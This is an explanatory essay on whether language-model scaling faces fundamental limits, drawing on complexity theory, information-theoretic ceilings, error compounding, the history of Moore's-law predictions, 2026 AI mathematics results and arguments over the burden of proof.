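Some problems seem to need more steps as they get longer. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two of the cups, a thousand times over. You could follow the ball through all thousand swaps in order. A quicker way is to combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps.

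Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, showed that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which is a standard conjecture, no such circuit can follow the cups once there are enough swaps.

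The limit therefore depends on an unproved assumption. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still called it a central open problem to show that explicit problems lie outside TC⁰. The theorem also doesn't specify a length at which a real model would fail. If each layer could do one round of combining swaps, 20 layers would be enough for a million swaps, and large models have many more layers.

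The limit no longer holds once a model writes out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a thousand tokens give it a thousand more consecutive steps. To follow the cups, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so that each pass has to handle only one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can write t tokens to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Each token records what the machine has just changed. When the machine reads part of its memory, the transformer uses attention to find the latest change there.

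| Tokens of reasoning for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any problem like the cups, with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

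The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, small changes to the standard design, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the longest reasoning in the table would probably take too much computation to run on a large model. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a separate proof that written reasoning lets a transformer with few layers solve step-by-step problems even with finite precision.

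Other kinds of network would probably share the single-pass limit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* points out that developers can train enormous models only because the work divides well among processors, and a design that does everything in parallel has few consecutive steps. Similarly, hardly anyone could take in a thousand swaps at a glance, but most people could follow them with a pencil and paper.

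### A ceiling set by the question

Even a perfect model can't answer reliably if the question leaves out something it needs. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

Y is the correct output, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about it before anyone reads the prompt, X. I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The prompt is the model's only input, and processing it can't add information about Y, so no model can exceed the ceiling.

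Suppose a user asks a model to guess a friend's name, which is equally likely to be any of eight. The uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the prompt contains no clue, R* is 0. If a clue leaves only two names, it removes 2 of the 3 bits, so R* is 0.67. If the prompt includes the name, R* is 1. The ceiling measures information rather than accuracy, so with two names left, R* is 0.67 but the best possible guess is right half the time. A person who had only the same prompt to go on would do no better.

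This ceiling isn't an obstacle for much of the work that matters to AI progress. Majumdar puts it at 1 for formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, because the prompt determines which answers are acceptable (though finding one may still be very hard). For factual questions and medical diagnosis, the ceiling can rise to 1 if someone supplies the missing information, for example through a search or another test.

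Majumdar finds a permanent gap only in tasks such as creative writing, where people disagree about what counts as correct. Even there, the gap limits how well anyone could predict one particular text, but a model can write a good poem without reproducing the reference text.

Majumdar supports the theory with benchmark scores. On the mathematics tests where the leading models score almost the same, their scores are nearly perfect. On most writing tests, their scores are also close together, but well below the maximum. This fits the theory, though the scores could also be similar because the models' developers are at a similar stage.

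Majumdar concludes that scaling will inevitably plateau without better designs. The mathematics supports a weaker claim, already implicit in the Chinchilla law, that some loss is irreducible and that expanding only the model or only the data eventually stops helping.

### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they write one token at a time and any token can go wrong. If each token has an independent chance ε of being an error, and one error ruins the text, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, this is

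0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 22,000.

Majumdar gives a more formal version in which errors become more likely once the text has gone off course. As printed, it assumes an error rate of at most ε, a condition that even a perfect model would meet. The conclusion requires an error rate of at least ε, and nobody has proved that language models have a minimum error rate. Without such a minimum, the argument sets no limit on scaling, because a model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much with the same chance of success.

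LeCun's calculation also assumes that errors are permanent. This assumption fails when a model can reread its work and correct its mistakes. If the model corrects a share c of its errors without adding new ones, the chance that no errors remain is about e^(−εn(1 − c)).

| Share of errors corrected | Chance that 10,000 tokens end up error-free |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
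| 99.9% | 99% |

Frequent checks let a model correct its errors using far fewer tokens. Suppose a program can tell whether a passage is correct. If the model writes all 10,000 tokens of a text before each check and starts again after every failure, it will need about 22,000 attempts, or 220 million tokens. If the program checks every 100 tokens and the model rewrites only the faulty passages, each attempt at a passage is correct 90% of the time, and the whole text takes about 11,000 tokens.

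This works only where something reveals the mistake. Majumdar expects frequent checks to help with code, where most rules apply locally, but not with poetry, where the quality of a line depends on lines the model hasn't written yet. If a model can't detect its errors, LeCun's arithmetic still applies.

Computers themselves depend on error correction. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, and many computers store extra bits to find and repair these errors. Language models have also produced long arguments that a single uncorrected error would invalidate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

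### How reliable models are now

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how often models fail at things that people find easy. Their exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the questions, the same five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

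Much of the drop comes from mistakes compounding. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent mistakes will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. To reach 99%, it would have to be right on 99.75% of tries, making about a twelfth as many mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues built each family in the exam from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the exam doesn't measure everyday reliability. Models look less reliable on it than they are on easy questions in general. Choosing questions this way also makes the exam good at finding weaknesses that single-try scores hide, which matters to anyone who wants to let a model work unsupervised.

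These results don't support a permanent floor on errors. For each model, Kelly and colleagues compared the share of families it could solve at least once with the share it solved consistently. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so reliability varies widely among models. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in the previous six months. If there were a floor, the error rate would stop falling even as models improved in other ways, and seeing that would take several more generations of models.

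Vision is the most likely place to find a persistent weakness. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Extra reasoning may help less with images because a model that misreads a picture can reason correctly from the wrong facts, so rechecking the reasoning won't reveal the mistake. If so, developers would have to improve how models take in images, which no theorem rules out.

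### How these limits compare with a transistor's

Engineers can compare their transistors with the channel length at which tunnelling becomes serious, but none of the arguments about language models includes a comparable number. The table lists what each argument would need to establish a limit on scaling.

| Argument | What else it applies to | What it would need to set a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
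| Diagonalization | Any program | Evidence that useful questions follow the rule in the proof |
| The halting problem | Any program | Important tasks that require one method for all programs |
| Limited memory | Any storage device | A maximum size for models, and no way to look things up |
| Few steps in a single pass | Any network that works in a fixed number of parallel steps | A reason why models couldn't write out their reasoning |
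| Missing information | Anyone who sees only the prompt | Valuable tasks for which nobody can supply the information |
| Compounding errors | Any process that can't correct itself | A minimum error rate, and errors that no check can find |

Several of these limits are as fundamental as Landauer's bound. But that bound is a quantity of energy, so engineers can measure how far above it their chips are. Only the memory limit allows a similar comparison, because anyone can count the bits in a model's parameters. Developers can raise that limit by building a larger model.

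## How have earlier predictions of a limit fared?

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law since the 1970s, usually too early, although engineers correctly foresaw some narrower limits. Predictions about what language models would never do have fared worse, and some were proved wrong within a year or two. Neither record rules out a limit, because a trend can continue past many predicted end dates and still stop later.

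### Early limits on transistors and light

In 1972 Bruno Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated how far transistors could shrink before the gate's insulator broke down or current flowed from source to drain regardless of the gate. Their smallest transistor had a channel a tenth as long as the shortest of the day, which would have allowed 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre, an encouraging result at the time. Chip makers have since passed that limit with better insulators and new transistor shapes. SMIC's current process, which isn't the densest, fits about 11 billion transistors into a square centimetre.

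Other early forecasts concerned lithography, the use of light to print a chip's pattern. The narrowest line that a machine can print is roughly

k₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. In the late 1970s many engineers expected light to fail at about 1 micrometre (1,000 nm), after which chip makers would need X-rays or beams of electrons.

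| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k₁ | Narrowest line (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s, mercury lamp | 436 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 1,250 |
| Late 2000s, laser with water under the lens | 193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 2019, extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |

The limit was real for the machines of the time, but the forecasters had treated three adjustable numbers as fixed. The optimists were also wrong, because extreme ultraviolet machines arrived many years later than they had predicted. Chip makers compensated for the delay by printing a single pattern in several exposures.

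In 1999 Paul Packan, an engineer at Intel, warned in the journal *Science* that the industry was approaching problems with no known solution, including current that tunnels through the gate's insulator. Intel dealt with that problem in 2007 by using a hafnium insulator, and transistor density rose about 300-fold in the two decades after the warning. Warnings like Packan's may have helped the industry overcome the problems they described. The industry's roadmap marked problems without a known solution in red, so researchers could see where work was needed.

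### Limits that did arrive

In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then a senior engineer at Intel, warned that if trends continued, processors would give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. Intel then hoped its Pentium 4 design would eventually reach 10 gigahertz. It cancelled a 4-gigahertz version in October 2004, and today's fastest desktop processors run at about 6. The engineers who worried about heat were right that it would be the limit, and roughly right about when.

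Computer memory reached a limit with less publicity. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as electric charge on a capacitor. The charge has to stay large enough to detect, and it depends on the area of the capacitor's plates, so makers could shrink a memory cell only by making its capacitor taller and narrower. DRAM improved exponentially until about 2010, but its density has only about doubled per decade since then.

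Each limit stopped one kind of improvement while others continued. For example, transistor density kept rising after Dennard scaling ended. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* treats this as the start of the industry's second era. During the first, the cost of a transistor fell 20% to 30% a year.

### Huang's declaration and Veedrac's reply

In January 2019 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Moore's law was over and that progress had slowed from tenfold every five years to perhaps twofold every ten. According to TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*, Huang had made similar claims since 2017, while Gelsinger, as Intel's chief executive, held that the law had only slowed. Each position suited the speaker's business, since Nvidia sells chip designs and Intel manufactures transistors. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* reports no consensus among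 experts on when the law will end.

The 2015 edition of the industry's official roadmap also forecast that transistors would stop shrinking in about 2021, after which chip makers would build upwards. imec now expects that change around 2030. The dates in the roadmap's successor have slipped too, so the forecasters predicted both the advances and their end too early.

In late 2021 a writer known as Veedrac published an essay disputing the pessimism of Huang and the roadmap. Transistor density had doubled every two and a half years for half a century, with very little deviation. Veedrac expected it to reach about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, some 20 times the density of Nvidia's chips at the time. Stacking 100 layers of such transistors would put about 100 trillion in a block 30 mm square and 4 mm thick. Even if transistors stopped shrinking, a rich company could still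 spend $10 billion on a single system.

Veedrac graded the essay in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. The densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 from 2020. If that gain took five years, density was doubling about every eleven and a half years, close to Huang's figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the M1 was unusually dense and no 2 nm chips had yet gone on sale. But the forecast for 2028 still looks far too high. TSMC and Intel claim 38 megabits of SRAM per square millimetre for their new processes, which is only about 230 million transistors at six per bit.

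Veedrac admitted failing to recognise in the essay how serious the stall in SRAM would be, but DRAM did slightly better than Veedrac had expected. In 2021 so many new kinds of memory were in development that Veedrac thought one was bound to replace DRAM, but there has been little news of most of them since. Veedrac concluded that ten candidate solutions had helped less than expected because new nanotechnologies rarely succeed.

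AI chips improved so quickly that Veedrac could no longer tell how much transistors had contributed. By January 2025 Huang was boasting about this speed, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law*. Huang may have been nearly right about transistors, but anyone who concluded in 2019 that AI chips would stall would have been badly wrong.

Veedrac was also right that spending more money could substitute for shrinking transistors. Nesov's estimate of the cost of the largest training systems of 2026 is more than twice the $10 billion in Veedrac's essay.

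One reader, jacob_cannell, gave a 65% chance that AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Veedrac was more pessimistic. After four years, the gain was about 2.9-fold at the same numerical precision. At that rate it would reach roughly eightfold by 2028, which is close enough to tenfold that the outcome is still uncertain.

### Four lines that language models weren't supposed to cross

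In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, listed four things that a sceptic might expect language models never to do. He had once expected such limits himself. Until about 2021, he regarded the models as toys and was fairly sure that predicting the next token couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs.

One proposed limit was learning from a few examples, such as picking up a board game from its rules or a programming language from its manual. Carlini noted that OpenAI's o3 had already solved visual puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense. In 2024 Google also gave Gemini a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and reported that it translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. A narrower limit remains, since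 models still acquire their general abilities from trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read, and what a model learns from a prompt doesn't change its parameters.

Another predicted limit was that models couldn't do better than their training data. Carlini cites models that learned chess from the games of weak players and then played better than any of them. This can happen because players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split among six different mistakes, 10% each. A model that always chooses the most common move will play the best one. This method can't find a move that no player would make, but reinforcement learning can, because it rewards success instead of resemblance to people.

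The third predicted limit was that models could not reason beyond a fixed number of steps. The theorem behind it still holds for a single pass through a transformer, but models now write out their reasoning, which spreads it over many passes. OpenAI's model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

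The remaining limit was producing new knowledge, which Carlini thought might be the last barrier. He also found it the hardest to define, because most new ideas are old ones applied to a different problem.

### New mathematics

AI models crossed the fourth line, at least in mathematics, during 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes the first results. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when certain functions can be reversed. On 1 August OpenAI followed with solutions to, or major advances on, ten more problems. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the company's estimate that the tokens for all ten would cost about $2,000.

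Some mathematicians thought the counterexamples showed little. Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, said the Jacobian result "tells us essentially nothing", because a machine can easily check a great many polynomials. He contrasted it with a proof, which has to cover every case.

OpenAI's next large release consisted mostly of proofs. On 6 October it published solutions to 372 open problems, only 78 of which were counterexamples (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model solved 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. It worked mostly from a single prompt (Zvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*) and needed an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per solution.

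On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for about 160 years. The proof is 17 million lines of code long, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025. AI's success doesn't come from being unusually good at finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

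OpenAI's model fully or partially solved roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed on. A list of those failures would be more useful for finding a limit than another list of successes.

A remaining objection is that proofs aren't the same as understanding. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. That could happen, but a week after the AI unit distance result, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

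The same article cites a forecast that did well. In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted a short golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics. He expected them to become good enough at proving theorems to transform research at some point in the following century, and they did so in 26 years.

### What the sceptics predicted

In January 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. He argued that no text spells this out. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions. A model can piece the fact together from many descriptions of spilled drinks and moving furniture, even if people seldom write it down.

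Marcus published an article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT and a year before GPT-4. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", but it came true within about a year.

Marcus's short-term predictions did better. In early 2024 he predicted that several companies would match GPT-4 that year, that GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint, that prices would fall sharply and that hallucinations would remain unsolved. He was broadly right, though he didn't foresee the reasoning models released that September. His later complaint that scaling alone isn't enough has also held up better than the claim that progress was hitting a wall.

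In a 2026 talk at Stanford, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that researchers had slowed the field by being too confident about what scaling couldn't do, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He said some had tied their identity to a position and ignored the data. His main evidence was a disproved mathematical conjecture, which he took as proof that language models can produce new knowledge.

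Altman is right about new knowledge. But the models that do this mathematics also depend on reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, so their success vindicates a broader approach than the one many sceptics criticised. Altman also conceded that on very long tasks requiring good judgment, language models "seem much worse than people". LeCun doesn't deny that the models are useful but calls them a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, so Altman's concession leaves part of his case intact.

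### Scoring the forecasters

People tend to quote the most extreme predictions in arguments. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, more systematically scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred.

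| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard problems with known answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task done with 80% success, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
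| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most, yet gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He attributes his errors partly to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He had also misread benchmark curves. Low scores tend to grow by multiples, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

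The misses in these six rows may reflect only one or two surprises, because a single unexpected acceleration would raise every benchmark score, and revenue, at once. The result also depends on the period, since someone scoring forecasts between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models could easily have concluded that people expected too much.

### Predictions that expected too much

Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who in the 1970s expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

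Extrapolation can also fail because funding falls, even when no physical limit has been reached. Carlini points out that NASA's share of the American federal budget rose about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, so an observer in the mid-1960s might reasonably have expected bases on the Moon. The share then fell by half in about five years and never recovered.

The leaders of AI companies have made more accurate predictions than their reputation suggests. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

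*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman, has received opposite verdicts. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Naam finds that it greatly overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI, and that the gap grows every month. Both can be right, because Todd relies largely on benchmarks and revenue, while Naam relies on messier work.

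Forecasts of economic upheaval have done worse than forecasts of what AI would be able to do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people keep saying AI will never do something shortly before it does, but thinks this makes the lack of visible disruption more puzzling.

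### What a run of false alarms is worth

According to an old joke, the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Failed predictions seem more typical than they were, since people repeat them because they are funny and rarely celebrate the engineers who foresaw that clock speeds would stop rising.

Even a complete record would be biased against predictions of a limit. Suppose someone had predicted every year since 1965 that Moore's law would end within twelve months, and it ended in 2030. They would have been wrong 65 times and right once, and just before the end, their record would have looked like overwhelming evidence against the prediction.

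Survival is still some evidence. If a trend has the same chance of ending each year, and at the outset every possible value of that chance is equally likely, a rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that a trend which has lasted n years will last another m:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Moore's law has held for about 60 years, if we overlook its recent slowdown, so by Laplace's rule of succession its chance of lasting ten more would be 61/71, or 86%. The scaling laws have held for about six years since Kaplan and colleagues described them, so by the same rule their chance of lasting ten more would be 7/17, or 41%.

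Moore's law looks much safer than the scaling laws if each is judged only by how long it has lasted. Few engineers would accept the 86%, because they know the size of an atom and can see that the spacing between transistors is levelling off. Nobody has a comparable measurement for language models that would show whether the 41% is too high or too low.

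## Who bears the burden of proof?

Anyone who claims that scaling will continue to a certain point, or stop there, has to give evidence. Someone who only doubts the claim doesn't have to prove the opposite. Engineers have met this burden for silicon transistors, because they know what goes wrong as transistors shrink, and at roughly what size. For language models, supporters of scaling have a long trend without an agreed explanation, and sceptics have no mechanism that predicts where the trend will stop. Governments and investors have to act anyway, and the evidence they need depends on how much harm a mistake would do them.

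### Carlini's argument

Carlini, who listed the four lines that models weren't supposed to cross, compares AI research to an attempt to reach the moon. A taller tower gets closer, and a hot-air balloon closer still, but getting there requires inventing the rocket. Many sceptics think language models are like the balloon, and Carlini used to agree.

His objection is that physics explains why towers and balloons can't reach the moon. A balloon rises only while it weighs less than the air it displaces, and there is no air for most of the way to the moon. Nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Critics have instead proposed limits that they expected models never to pass, and models have since passed several.

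Carlini's other example is the vacuum tube, the glass switch that early computers used. Physics rules out a computer with a million tubes per square inch, since each tube's filament and bulb would have to fit in a space a thousandth of an inch wide. This limit didn't stop computing, because engineers replaced the tube with the transistor.

Carlini then argues the other side. If he claimed that he could build a magic box that does everything a person can do, only better, he would have to show that it was possible, not just point out that nobody had proved it impossible. Models have overcome some obstacles, but larger ones may lie ahead. Developers could run out of data, chips or money. Reinforcement learning could be a trick that works only once, and each new trick could be harder to find than the last.

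Carlini still believes something fundamental will get in the way of exponential progress, but he has "no earthly idea" what. His only reason is that people who scale a technology up across many orders of magnitude usually run into problems they didn't foresee. He is therefore unsure who bears the burden of proof. If someone has shown a trend over six orders of magnitude and says it will continue for three more, perhaps the doubter has to explain why it won't.

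He concludes that everyone should have wide margins of error. In March 2025 he thought it possible that models would outdo human experts at most valuable mental work within three to five years, and also possible that they would improve only in ordinary ways. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord likewise argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world.

Carlini also said he would become more sceptical of rapid growth if, within a year or two, nobody showed how to train new models on the outputs of existing ones. He said more disappointing models like GPT-4.5, or a loss of funding, would point to a plateau. So far the signs favour growth, since reinforcement learning on models' own attempts has become routine and spending has kept rising. But these signs are little evidence of what happens after another three orders of magnitude.

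### The case against extrapolating

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put the burden of proof on people who extrapolate the scaling trend. In "AI scaling myths", a 2024 post on their blog AI Snake Oil, they call such extrapolation "baseless speculation".

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that scaling laws describe loss, while users care about what a model can do. Larger models have gained new abilities so far, but the two writers know of no regularity that would make this continue. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly complains that people who expect scaling to work conclude, with virtually no proof, that it will lead to artificial general intelligence.

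Their other reason is that you can't tell from a trendline whether it is about to flatten. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then stopped rising in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and brought little benefit. Aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s, mainly because buyers came to value fuel efficiency over speed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. Marcus makes the same point more harshly, noting that Ponzi schemes also grow until they collapse.

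Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the gap between loss and ability, but their clock-speed example supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. Forecasters may not learn much from a trendline, but they can still study whatever drives it. The graph of clock speeds showed no sign of trouble, but in 2001 Gelsinger used measurements of heat to predict roughly when it would come.

They also claim there is "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence, a forecast that needs evidence too. They cite language models' poor results on unfamiliar tasks, which have improved a great deal since 2024, and the fact that every traditional machine-learning model eventually reached a plateau. The word "alone" makes the forecast hard to test, because developers always change their methods when they change the size of their models.

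*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of compute. Researchers could refute it by finding that loss has stopped falling, but it matters only if lower loss brings new abilities. The strong version is that new abilities will emerge unpredictably as loss falls. No result could refute this, because if an expected ability fails to appear, a supporter can always say that a larger model will have it.

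Sceptics want supporters to name the abilities they expect and register their predictions before running the tests. They also warn that the choice of score can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets about 3% of answers completely right, and if it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it gets about 59%. It would also help if sceptics said where they expect the limits to be, because a claim that progress will stop at some unstated point is as hard to refute as a claim that an ability will appear someday.

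### Four different claims

Much of the argument about limits comes from treating four claims as one.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling will continue for a stated distance | A trend that has correctly predicted larger runs, and enough chips, power, data and money to cover the distance | A well-run larger model that clearly misses the prediction |
| Scaling will end somewhere | Any finite resource | Nothing anyone could observe |
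| Scaling will end soon | A measured slowdown, or a measured resource that is running out | Continued progress past the stated date |
| Scaling has a fundamental limit at a named point | A known mechanism, measured quantities, and a reason why no workaround exists for the technology | A system of the same kind that passes the point |

Hoffmann and colleagues provided the right kind of evidence for continued scaling when they predicted Chinchilla's performance from much smaller training runs. Their success supports extrapolating only loss, and not much beyond a similar increase in scale. Someone who predicts that a larger model will be able to run a company needs separate evidence that lower loss brings that ability.

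It is easy to show that scaling will end somewhere, because the world has finite energy. But the energy limit that Ho and colleagues estimated is too far away to help with planning. Carlini also expects a limit but doesn't say where it is.

Showing that scaling will end soon is much harder. Every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, as people often argue, but the two look almost identical at first. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the exponential it started on, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below. Measurement error can easily hide gaps that small. Yet the quantity needs only about 6.6 of its original doubling times to go from 1% of the ceiling to half of it.

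Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives examples of people who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for solar installations. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's measurements of AI abilities and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released beat the forecast. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves* suggests that anyone who invokes an S-curve should state its maximum and midpoint, with error bars.

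A fundamental limit at a named point requires a calculation like the one for silicon channels, which no theorem about language models provides.

Confusing these claims leads to two common mistakes. Some people show that scaling must end somewhere and conclude that it will end soon. Others point out that past predictions of an imminent end were wrong and conclude that there is no fundamental limit.

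### What "burden of proof" means

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore illustrated the burden of proof with an example about an investment. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. M will invest only if convinced that the property will be profitable. If M remains in doubt, A loses, so A bears what Wigmore called the risk of non-persuasion. B can win without saying anything, but this is risky because B doesn't know how little it might take to convince M.

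Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, use this example to explain a legal distinction between two burdens. The burden of persuasion is the duty to prove the main claim by the end, and it stays with the same side throughout a trial. The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence on a particular issue, and it can move back and forth. The standard of proof also varies. Most civil cases require only that the evidence favour one side, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

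They also distinguish a dissent, in which one side makes a claim and the other only doubts it, from a dispute, in which the two sides make opposite claims. Someone who says "you haven't shown that scaling will continue" is dissenting and has nothing to prove, but someone who says "scaling can't continue" is disputing and needs evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dissent, but when they write "virtually no chance" they are making an opposite claim, which needs evidence.

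Carlini's question is about whether a doubter can shift the burden of production just by asking what might go wrong. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes two theories. In the first, asking a critical question is enough, and the argument fails until its proponent answers. In the second, the questioner must first give some evidence.

Gordon and colleagues think the burden of proof depends on which part of an argument someone questions. The proponent always has to support an ordinary premise, but has to defend an assumption only if someone questions it. An exception is a special circumstance that would defeat the argument, and the person who raises it has to provide evidence for it.

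One argument for continued progress is that loss has fallen predictably over six orders of magnitude, so it will keep falling over the next three. The past trend is an ordinary premise of this argument. It also depends on the assumption that developers will have enough chips, data and money, so anyone making the argument should answer a doubter who asks where the next hundred trillion tokens will come from. An unknown barrier in the structure of language models is better treated as an exception, so someone who raises it should offer a reason to think it exists but need not prove it.

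Who bears the burden of proof depends on how far the trend is being extrapolated. If a trend has held over six orders of magnitude, it is reasonable to presume that it will hold a little longer, but not that it will hold for another thirty orders of magnitude.

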